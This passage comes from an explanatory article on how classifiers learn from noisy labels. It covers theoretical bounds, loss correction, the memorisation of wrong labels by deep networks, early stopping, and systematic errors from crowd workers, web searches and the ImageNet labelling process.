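If the learner doesn't know $\varepsilon$, it can use an upper bound instead. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of being right 80% of the time. With a thousand candidate rules, about 1,600 travelers are enough if 20% of the labels are wrong, 14,400 if 40% are, and 57,600 if 45% are. The theorem covers only the amount of data needed, and Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable.

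The errors don't have to be random in every respect. Diochnos shows that learning requires no more data if an adversary can choose whether to flip each label in a randomly chosen minority. Because that minority is chosen at random, every input on average keeps its correct label more than half the time.

An adversary who can also replace the inputs does far more damage. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that uses two rules. They agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one, which has probability $\tau$. The adversary replaces a fraction $\tau/(1+\tau)$ of the examples with the rare input and the wrong label. The rare input then appears equally often with each label, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. For a target error rate of 10%, no algorithm can tolerate 9.1% of this noise, although a learner can tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%.

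### Correcting the loss when the noise is known

If the transition matrix is known, a learner can do better than follow the most common label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) for two classes whose labels flip at different rates. They altered the loss so that its average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to many classes and tested two corrections on neural networks.

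The backward correction multiplies the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse matrix $T^{-1}$. With two classes and 20% random flips, an example labeled "positive" gets a loss of $1.33\,\ell_{+} - 0.33\,\ell_{-}$, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. An example labeled "negative" gets $1.33\,\ell_{-} - 0.33\,\ell_{+}$. For a truly positive example, the first formula applies 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average is exactly $\ell_+$.

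The forward correction leaves the labels unchanged and adds the noise to the network's output. The network outputs class probabilities $q$, the training program computes $T^\top q$, and the loss compares the result with the noisy label. The fit is best when $T^\top q$ equals the noisy posterior $T^\top \eta$. If $T$ has an inverse, $q$ must then equal the clean posterior $\eta$, even when the most common label is wrong.

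Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections with errors that followed a pattern. On MNIST, they changed 2s to 7s, 3s to 8s and 7s to 1s, and swapped 5s and 6s, each with probability 0.6. The most common label was therefore wrong for five of the ten digits, and a network that followed it perfectly would get about half the test digits right. The uncorrected network scored 53.0%. The table compares it with the forward correction on three datasets, each with 60% of the labels changed in the affected classes:

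| Dataset | Clean labels | Noisy, uncorrected | Corrected, matrix known | Corrected, matrix estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (14 layers) | 87.8% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, the networks recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the noisy labels still contained most of the information, but the networks needed the matrix to use it. Under 20% random noise on MNIST, theory predicts that no correction is needed, and using the matrix raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 97.3%.

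The last column shows how hard it is to estimate the matrix from noisy data alone. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels and, for each label, found the images to which the network gave that label with the highest probability. They treated these images as clear examples of the class and read the matrix from the network's outputs. But if 60% of 5s carry the label "6" and 60% of 6s carry the label "5", the images most likely to carry the label "5" are 6s. The method then swaps the two digits, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy on MNIST.

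### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues analyzed instance-dependent noise with a quantity called relative signal strength. For an input $x$ it is

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i \tilde\eta_i(x) - \tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i \eta_i(x) - \eta_j(x)}.$$

The denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over class $j$, and the numerator is the lead of the most common label over label $j$. The ratio measures how much of the true lead survives in the labels, and the minimum picks out the class for which least survives. (A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite, so the best class never competes with itself.)

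Zhu and colleagues give an example with three classes. The second class is certainly correct, so the clean posterior is (0, 1, 0), and the noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The ratio is $(0.6-0.3)/(1-0) = 0.3$ for the first class and $(0.6-0.1)/(1-0) = 0.5$ for the third. The relative signal strength is the smaller of the two, 0.3. If the noisy posterior were (0, 0, 1), the third label would be the most common, and the ratio for the third class would be $(1-1)/(1-0) = 0$, so the signal strength would be zero. The same is true wherever the most common noisy label is wrong.

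Random noise shrinks every lead by the same factor, so the signal strength equals $c$ at every input. With ten classes, $c$ is 0.44 when half the labels are wrong and 0.11 when 80% are wrong.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose the signal strength is above some level $\kappa$ for all but a fraction $\beta$ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues bound the excess error, which is how far a classifier's error rate on true classes lies above the lowest achievable one. They prove that for any method of learning from $n$ noisy examples, there is some problem of this kind on which the expected excess error is at least

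$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". They then consider the simplest method, which treats every label as correct and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest. On every problem of this kind, its expected excess error is at most

$$\beta + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right).$$

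$\tilde O$ means "at most a constant multiple of, ignoring logarithmic factors", and $V$ measures how varied the available classifiers are. The upper bound assumes that one of these classifiers always returns the most common label.

The upper bound follows from the definition of signal strength. Where the strength exceeds $\kappa$, picking a class other than the best one increases the true error by at most $1/\kappa$ times the increase in disagreement with the noisy labels. A classifier that fits the noisy labels nearly as well as possible must therefore be nearly as accurate as possible on these inputs. The remaining inputs add at most $\beta$ to its error, even if it gets all of them wrong.

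The part that depends on $n$ shrinks as the number of examples grows. To keep it constant as the labels get noisier, the number of examples has to grow as $1/\kappa^2$. With ten classes, that means about 5 times as many examples as with clean labels when half the labels are wrong, and 81 times as many when 80% are wrong. The mutual-information rule gave 4.5 and 52, so the two accounts roughly agree.

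The part that depends on $\beta$ doesn't shrink with more data. In the proof of the lower bound, some inputs always receive the label "1", although their true class could be any of the $K$ classes. All $K$ possibilities produce the same training data, so neither more examples nor a better algorithm can identify the true class. If each class is equally likely to be the true one, any answer for these inputs is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$.

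This is also why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. On those inputs, the noise-ignorant method answers "1" and may be wrong every time, while random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time. A learner could gain those ten percentage points only if it knew which inputs to guess on, and it can't learn that from noisy labels.

This worst-case result doesn't contradict the success of loss correction. Patrini and colleagues assumed that the errors did not depend on the individual image, and they got their best results when they supplied the true matrix. With a known matrix or some clean labels, one can distinguish between possibilities that noisy labels alone leave open.

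For some human labels, $\beta$ may be small. In the noisiest version of the crowd workers' CIFAR-10 labels, 40.2% are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label is wrong for no more than about 4% of images. The estimate is rough because it uses the outputs of two trained classifiers in place of the real clean and noisy posteriors.

Ignoring the noise also worked well in practice, provided the noisy labels trained only a small part of the model. Zhu and colleagues took image features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the noisy labels. Trained on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-100, the classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best specialized method on a public leaderboard. With the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels it reached 95.7%, slightly below the leading method's 96.3%. These results depend heavily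 on the quality of the features, so the comparison doesn't measure noise handling alone. When they trained all of a large network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased.

### Bounds from 2026

*The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds specifically for deep networks and allows training examples that depend on one another, such as successive measurements. The bound has separate parts for limited data, dependence between examples, and the network's inability to represent the ideal classifier exactly. The paper bounds the loss against true labels only for a network trained on clean labels. For a network trained on noisy labels, it bounds the loss against noisy labels, so it doesn't establish how often the network is right. That depends on a link between noisy and true error, such as relative signal strength.

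Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, add the missing information by combining a large noisy dataset with a small one that experts have checked. Their main application is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. If $\rho_+$ is the share of pneumonia cases labeled healthy and $\rho_-$ the share of healthy cases labeled pneumonia, the formula for the noisy posterior becomes

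$$\tilde\eta(x) = \rho_- + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x).$$

Suppose the labels miss 40% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients. A scan with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia gets a pneumonia label 32.5% of the time. A network that has learned to predict the probability of a pneumonia label should therefore report pneumonia when its output is above 32.5%. With the usual 50% cutoff, it would report pneumonia only when the true probability was above 82%.

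Zhu, Zhang and Ren estimate the two error rates from the checked scans, which have both an expert label and an automatic one, and learn the noisy posterior from the large dataset. The rates may vary between scans but must add up to less than one for each. Because a small checked set gives imprecise rates, they relabel only scans that are clearly above or below the corrected cutoff. For scans near the cutoff, they either ask experts for labels or assign provisional ones at random in a way that preserves the uncertainty.

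## When does a network memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out?

Random errors cancel only if a network pools the labels of similar examples. A network with enough weights can instead store each example's label separately, including the wrong ones, so the errors don't cancel. Many large networks do both at different points in training.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left no rule to learn. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned the random labels of all 50,000 training pictures. Training used the same settings as for real labels and took only a small multiple of the usual time, although the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down badly. On new pictures the network scored 9.8%, about the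 same as guessing. With real labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set but scored 85.8% on new pictures. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from a thousand classes.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for learning theory. The classical explanation for networks' good results on new data was that they were effectively simple despite their size. But a simple model would have made many errors on random training labels, and these networks made almost none. Regularisation techniques, which discourage close fitting, didn't explain the good results either. With them switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with real labels, removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

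These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which networks classified over 90% of digits correctly despite 100 random labels per clean one. A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels could easily memorise the wrong labels in a noisy dataset. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, at every noise level, and their error rate on new pictures rose steadily with the noise. Robustness to noise must therefore depend on whether training goes far enough for the network to memorise the wrong labels.

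### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on data with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked well before the networks had fitted their training sets, then fell as they fitted the rest. The researchers also trained a simple network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data from a different random starting point. With real data, the network got many of the same examples right every time and many others wrong every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

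The digit experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes show what happens to the mislabelled training images themselves:

| Labels wrong | Mislabelled images given their true label after 5 passes | Mislabelled images given their wrong label after 200 passes | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 20.0% |

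After five passes through the training set, the network correctly classified most of the images it had seen only with wrong labels. By the end of training, its accuracy on new digits was close to the share of correct training labels, so it had lost almost all of its advantage over the labels.

Stopping early preserves that advantage, and choosing when to stop doesn't necessarily require clean labels. If the errors are random and the true class is still the most common label, a more accurate network also matches more of the noisy labels, as Angluin and Laird argued for two classes. With 40% noise and ten classes, a network that is 96.5% accurate would match about 58% of held-out noisy labels, and one that is 65.9% accurate would match about 41%. Someone with only noisy data could therefore set some of it aside and stop training when the match rate peaks.

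### Why agreement wins at first

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed an explanation for the order of learning. The gradient of an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights changes its loss most. Gradient descent updates the weights using the average gradient of many examples. Similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other in the average, so training favours changes that help many examples at once.

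The effect can be large. For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the average gradient. Take $m$ examples whose gradients all have length $g$. If the gradients point the same way, the average also has length $g$, and its square is $g^2$. If they are all at right angles to each other, the squared length is only

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m g_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m g^2 = \frac{g^2}{m}.$$

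The loss therefore falls $m$ times faster when the examples agree (*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, 2022). A randomly mislabelled example has few others that support its label, so the network has to fit it more or less separately.

Suppose a network trains on 100 similar photographs of cats, 70 labelled "animal" and 30 labelled "object". Before training, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so each "animal" label pushes the "animal" score up by 0.5 and each "object" label pushes it down by 0.5, for a total push of 35 − 15 = 20 towards "animal". These pushes balance once the network gives "animal" a probability of 0.7, since 70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7. A network that could use only what the photographs have in common would stop there, at the noisy posterior. But each photograph also has its own details, such as the pattern of a carpet, and pushes along these individual directions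 don't cancel. Each mislabelled photograph now pushes with a strength of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for each of the others. If training continues, the network uses the details to fit the wrong labels.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. Their data form two clusters in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. At first the average gradient points towards the correct boundary, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples improves. The correctly labelled examples then contribute less to the gradient, while the mislabelled ones contribute more. The classifier eventually memorises every wrong label, because with so many dimensions it can fit each example separately.

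Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs form tight clusters and that only a limited share of the labels in each cluster is wrong, at most a quarter when there are two classes. After a certain number of gradient descent steps, the network predicts the true label of every training example. To fit the wrong labels, its weights would have to move much further from their starting values. The wrong labels can follow any pattern within these limits, so the guarantee comes from each cluster having a clear majority of correct labels.

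Networks can fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first passes through the training data. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found this in two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used the whole training set for each step instead of small batches. A three-layer network on MNIST did the same. Liu and Lu suggest that this kind of training can push the network harder to fit each mislabelled example than each correctly labelled one. In such cases, early stopping can't reliably separate correct from wrong labels.

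### Cats labelled as objects

The cat experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal shows how a network classifies new inputs after fitting every training label. They changed the label of 30% of the cats from "animal" to "object". Cats are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so only 3% of all labels were wrong.

Although the labels contained so little noise, the network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected. No label distinguished a cat from a dog, so the errors could plausibly have spread over all the animals. They were concentrated on cats because the network had learned to recognise cats as a group without any labels for them.

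The result is surprising because "animal" was still the most common label for cats, so a network that always predicted that label for them would have made no extra errors. The interpolating network instead behaved as if it were sampling from the labels given to cats, although once trained, it always gives the same answer for the same picture. The randomness comes from which training cats were mislabelled.

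Nakkiran and Bansal then relabelled images from one CIFAR-10 class as another with probability $p$, varied from 0 to 1. A classifier that always predicted the most common label would never make this error below $p = 0.5$ and would always make it above. The network's error rate instead rose almost in line with $p$. In another test, 50% of the images in each class kept their correct label, 30% received one wrong label and 20% received another. The network gave new images the same wrong labels in similar proportions.

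They call this distributional generalization. They conjecture that an interpolating classifier's answers on new inputs have nearly the same distribution as the training labels, within any group of inputs that this type of classifier could learn to recognise. This condition explains why a network without convolution is an exception, since it can't reliably tell cats from dogs and so doesn't confine the errors to cats.

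Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30% of training cats are labelled "object", then about 30% of new cats will have one of those as their nearest neighbour and so be labelled "object" too. They suggest, as an intuition, that neural networks may behave in a similarly local way, but they don't prove it.

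Nakkiran and Bansal found that a vote among separately trained networks came much closer to returning the mode than single networks did. If each network had an independent 30% chance of calling a given cat an object, a majority of eleven would make that error only 7.8% of the time. Early stopping had a similar effect, because a network that hadn't yet fitted the wrong training labels didn't reproduce them on new pictures either.

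### How much of the noise comes through

Memorising wrong labels can reduce accuracy less than the cat experiment suggests. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) sorts interpolating methods, which fit every training label, by their error on new data. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest achievable despite the noise, catastrophic if the method does no better than guessing, and tempered if the error falls in between. In the paper's experiments, overfitting was tempered in networks trained to interpolation but benign in those stopped early.

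The number of input dimensions also affects how much memorised wrong labels harm accuracy on new inputs. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, on a simple two-class problem, overfitting gradually becomes benign as the dimension increases. Earlier experiments in low dimensions had found that the error on true labels rose almost linearly with the label noise. Roughly, a memorised wrong label affects only nearby inputs, and in high dimensions few new inputs fall close enough to it.

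*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports results for an ordinary convolutional network after 200 passes through MNIST. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular wrong class, the network ended at 56.5% accuracy, close to the 55% of labels that were correct. When the wrong labels were random, the network was more accurate than its labels, ending at 66.1% with 50% of them wrong and 94.1% with 20% wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes measured only 85.5% at 20% noise using a network without convolution, so the type of network also affects how much label noise lowers accuracy.

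A bigger network can even help. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more hidden units for noisy MNIST data than for clean data, and they suggest that extra capacity lets a network store exceptions without disturbing what it has learned from the rest. Liu and Lu found that test error peaked when the network was just large enough to fit all the labels, then fell as they made it larger.

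### Memorised errors in language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them labelled with answers in which every digit was wrong. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end it had learned nearly all of them and was still close to perfect on new sums, whereas a model that sampled its answers from the noisy label distribution would have got about 5% wrong.

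The model also kept computing the right answers to the sums it had memorised wrongly. Du and colleagues read off the answer each layer would give if its output went straight to the end of the network. At the second-to-last layer, the first digit of this answer matched the correct one about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which require working out who the mentor is. When they erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, its recall of memorised wrong answers also got worse. The model seems to have stored the errors as adjustments to its ordinary reasoning.

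Liu and Lu trained a network on modular addition under much heavier noise, with 80% of the labels wrong. Networks that learn this task represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. After training, Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The filtered network was nearly perfect on new sums, although the unfiltered one was not. This shows that a network can learn a rule and still give wrong answers, but the filter depends on knowing what the solution to this task looks like.

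Larger pretrained models show similar stages when fine-tuned on noisy labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* describes work by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT, an early language model, went through phases of fitting, settling and memorisation. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong, methods that train only a small set of weights were generally more robust than full training. They attribute this to the methods' limited capacity to memorise.

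*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes a method for correcting wrong stored answers early in reinforcement learning. Correct solutions tend to become more frequent early in training, even on problems whose stored answer is wrong. The method therefore replaces a stored answer when the model's most common answer differs from it and keeps becoming more frequent. It can't correct an error that the model makes increasingly often.

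### Two ways to copy an error

A network may copy an error because it has fitted individual wrong labels, or because the wrong label is the most common one for that kind of input. Several remedies work in the first case. Liu and colleagues keep a running average $t$ of the network's own past outputs for each example, and add a term to the loss that rewards agreement with it:

$$-\ln p_{\text{label}} + \lambda \ln\bigl(1 - \langle p, t\rangle\bigr).$$

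Here $p$ is the network's current output, $\langle p, t\rangle$ measures its overlap with the average $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. Because the average comes largely from the period before memorisation, the term keeps the network close to its early, mostly correct answers. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels redrawn at random, the term raised accuracy from 53.8% to 73.9%. With 40% class-dependent noise, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%.

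Han and colleagues train two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. Early in training, these examples are more likely to have correct labels. The method raised final accuracy on MNIST from 66.1% to 91.3% when half the labels were wrong at random. Arpit and colleagues found that, among standard forms of regularisation, dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the best at slowing memorisation without harming accuracy on real data.

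More data helps a network average out wrong labels only if the network stops fitting every label. Nakkiran and Bansal don't expect a network that fits every training label to approach predicting the most common label for each input if its size grows along with the data. Arpit and colleagues found that when the network's size is fixed, memorising random data takes longer as the dataset grows, until the network no longer has the capacity to memorise it all.

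None of these remedies helps when the most common label is wrong, and some do harm. Early stopping would make an interpolating network less accurate on such inputs, because the network would then return the most common label every time instead of behaving like a sampler, which is at least sometimes right. More data would only make the wrong label's lead clearer. Han and colleagues set their pair-flip noise at 45% for this reason, noting that above 50% no method can learn the right classes without additional assumptions.

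## What happens when the wrong labels follow a pattern, as people's labels do?

When many people make the same mistake, the most common label for an image can be wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of huskies and 10,000 of wolves, and 2,000 of the huskies belong to a grey breed that every annotator mistakes for a wolf. Only a tenth of the labels are wrong, but for a grey husky the noisy posterior probability of "wolf" is 1. A network can learn to classify grey huskies as wolves, and the labels contain no evidence that this is a mistake.

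If the same 2,000 errors are instead scattered at random over all the huskies, every kind, including the grey ones, has the right label about 80% of the time, so the most common label is right for every kind. Suppose the network in effect takes a vote among similar photographs. A vote among 11 photographs of grey huskies gives "wolf" about 1% of the time, and a vote among 101 almost never does. But if every annotator labels grey huskies "wolf", the vote is always "wolf", and more photographs only make the network more confident. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from past cases, gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next grey husky will be labelled "wolf" after $n$ have been. This probability is 92% after 10 photographs and 99.9% after 1,000.

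For a network that returns the mode, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Errors scattered over all huskies | Errors all on grey huskies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Network's true error rate | 0% | 10% |
| Grey huskies misclassified | 0% | 100% |
| Score on test labels from the same annotators | 90% | 100% |

As in the earlier ten-class example, the noisy test labels rank the two networks in the wrong order.

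With two classes, the mode is wrong once more than half the labels for grey huskies are wrong, so the annotators don't have to be unanimous. The lower bound for such inputs then rules out a general fix that uses only the noisy labels. Zhu, Zhang and Ren use the same animals to illustrate a milder error, in which annotators label wolves "husky" at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle. If that rate is below one half, the mode is still right, but a network trained to interpolation may copy the minority error, as in the cat experiment.

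### Which patterns a network can learn

A pattern in the errors does harm only if the network can detect it. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by colouring one pixel pink near the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture and making the pixel's position the correct label. They then replaced the correct labels of some pictures with the pictures' ordinary classes, such as "cat" or "truck". These wrong labels follow a consistent rule, but only a network that can recognise cats and trucks can learn it.

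The experiment used a convolutional network, which is good at recognising objects, and a network without convolution, which is poor at this but needs fewer examples than the convolutional network to learn the pixel's position. Both networks trained until they fitted nearly all the labels.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy without convolution | Accuracy with convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
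| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

With 75% of the labels replaced, the most common label was wrong for about nine pictures in ten, so a network that gave every picture its most common label would have scored about 10%. The network without convolution probably did so much better because it could barely recognise the objects, so the wrong labels were close to random for it. The same error can therefore be systematic for one network and random for another, and a network that is better at recognising objects can be more likely to learn the wrong labels for them.

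Li and colleagues propose that a network is more robust to wrong labels when its architecture suits the correct rule better than the rule behind the errors. They measure the fit by how many examples the network needs to learn each rule. To measure robustness, they freeze the trained network, fit a linear model to its internal features using a small set of clean labels, and test that model rather than the network's own answers.

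One of their experiments used graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The correct label was the largest value stored at any node, and the wrong labels gave the largest number of edges at any node. All three networks had large errors when many labels were wrong. The linear model cut the error by factors of about 10 and 1,000 for the two networks whose design suited the correct rule, but barely reduced it for the third, whose design suited counting edges.

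A network can learn to tell classes apart while learning the wrong labels for them. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Li and colleagues changed 80% of the labels to the next class on the list. An 18-layer residual network trained on these labels reached 7.4% accuracy. DivideMix, a method that treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled, lowered accuracy to 0.2%. But a linear model that used the DivideMix network's features, with clean labels for a tenth of the data, reached 76.1%.

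Clean labels might not correct the network's errors on grey huskies as easily. Li and colleagues' theorem covers errors that depend on the same features as the correct answer, as when a whole class gets the wrong name. When grey huskies are labeled as wolves, training does little to develop features that separate the two.

Other specialised methods besides DivideMix can also do worse than ordinary training. Islam and colleagues had four image classifiers label degraded CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained new networks on those labels. When the contrast was severely reduced, 47.3% of the labels were wrong. Many of the errors fell on "cat", and only 26% of the pictures with that label showed cats. The researchers compared these labels with an existing benchmark in which 47.8% of the labels were wrong but the errors were less concentrated. Ordinary training scored 63.3% on the benchmark and 59.1%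 on the low-contrast labels. The paired-network method of Han and colleagues, which trains on the examples with the lowest loss, scored 65.8% on the benchmark but only 42.8% on the low-contrast labels. Its score fell to 22.1% when the new networks trained on the degraded photographs themselves. The method keeps wrong labels that match what a picture looks like, because they have a low loss.

### Wrong labels from image searches

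These experiments used artificial errors. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected natural ones by searching Google for images of the 100 everyday classes in the Mini-ImageNet dataset and the 196 car models in the Stanford Cars dataset. Three to five people judged whether each image's label was correct. The researchers then replaced up to 80% of the clean training images with wrongly labelled images from the web. For comparison, they made synthetic versions that kept the original images but gave them random wrong labels.

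With 60% of the labels wrong, ordinary training gave these results on clean test images. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end:

| Dataset and starting point | Synthetic errors, best / final | Web errors, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 44.6% / 26.0% | 57.6% / 49.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 80.5% / 40.9% | 78.6% / 70.3% |
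| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 9.1% / 6.8% | 66.2% / 66.2% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 47.5% / 32.8% | 73.2% / 71.4% |

Networks generally did much better with web errors than with synthetic ones, although web errors are far less random. The exception is the best accuracy of pretrained networks on Mini-ImageNet. Those networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, the source of Mini-ImageNet's classes.

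The web errors mostly affect different inputs from the errors in the husky example, so the results don't contradict it. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) gives the example of "ladybug", whose wrong images include flies and other bugs that are not among the dataset's classes. The web version of Mini-ImageNet has about 500 training images per class, so at 60% noise about 200 of the images labelled "ladybug" show ladybugs and about 300 show other things. Few if any actual ladybugs have a wrong label, so the noisy posterior for a ladybug is close to 100% "ladybug". With synthetic noise, 60% of the ladybugs themselves have wrong labels.

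A network trained on the web version may well learn to label flies as ladybugs. This doesn't lower its test score, because the test has no class for flies. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the wrong web images resemble the right ones and so still teach the network something useful about the class.

Some web errors are more like the huskies. A Honda Civic is easier to confuse with a Honda Accord from the side than from the front. If most side views of Civics had the label "Accord", a network would learn the mistake and lose accuracy on the test. The annotators recorded only whether each label was right, not what the picture showed, so the experiment doesn't reveal how many errors were of this kind.

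Web errors did less damage than synthetic ones but were harder to counteract. The researchers' own method, MentorMix, gives less weight to examples with a high loss and blends pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet with 80% of the labels wrong, it raised the best accuracy from 25.9% to 59.9% with synthetic errors, but only from 48.8% to 50.2% with web errors. Early stopping also helped little with web errors on Stanford Cars, because accuracy hardly fell after its peak.

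### Crowd workers' mistakes

Wei and colleagues had crowd workers relabel CIFAR-10. The workers chose among the same ten classes that the test uses, so their mistakes do affect test inputs. Three workers labelled each training image. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label was wrong for 9% of images. The researchers also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label for every image that at least one worker got wrong.

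To find out whether the errors depended on the image, they divided each class into five groups of similar-looking pictures. Workers made different mistakes on different groups of deer, for example, and a statistical test put the probability of such differences arising by chance at about $10^{-36}$. They then generated synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as the human ones, but with errors that ignored the individual image. Because the two sets of labels have the same error rates for each class, a comparison isolates the effect of which images the errors fall on:

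| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The same network scored 92.9% with clean labels, so synthetic errors at the lowest rate reduced its accuracy by less than one point, and human errors reduced it by about five. The network trained on majority labels was slightly less accurate than those labels, which were right 91% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones, which they attribute to the fact that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures.

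DivideMix, however, recovered most of the lost accuracy. It scored 95.0% with the majority labels and 92.6% with the worst ones, within 0.3 points of its results on synthetic noise. It could do this because crowd workers rarely all make the same mistake on CIFAR-10. The published figures imply that all three workers agreed on a wrong label for about 240 of the 50,000 images, or 0.5%. Independent random errors would produce only about three such images, but some of the 240 may be errors in the official labels.

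The workers found CIFAR-100 harder, and 40.2% of their labels were wrong. On this dataset, networks trained with human errors and with synthetic errors reached similar accuracies, 55.5% and 56.7%. Some of the workers' "errors" were reasonable answers. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

### Did networks overtake ImageNet's labels?

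The way ImageNet was labeled can lead different people to make the same mistakes. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked people whether each picture contained that class. Someone shown a school bus and asked whether it is a "passenger car" may well say yes, because the screen doesn't show a better label.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. Six models proposed labels, and five people judged whether each proposal applied. Several labels could be right for one picture, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any of them. The researchers then scored the original labels in the same way as the networks:

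| Source of answers | Accuracy against the new labels |
|---|---|
| Combination of the three best networks | 91.20% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 90.55% |
| BiT-L | 90.54% |
| Original ImageNet labels | 90.02% |
| Best network without outside training data | 88.65% |

The best networks beat the original labels, but only by about half a point each, and they had also trained on images from outside ImageNet. No network trained on ImageNet alone beat the original labels, so the table doesn't show that averaging out the errors in those labels was enough to beat them.

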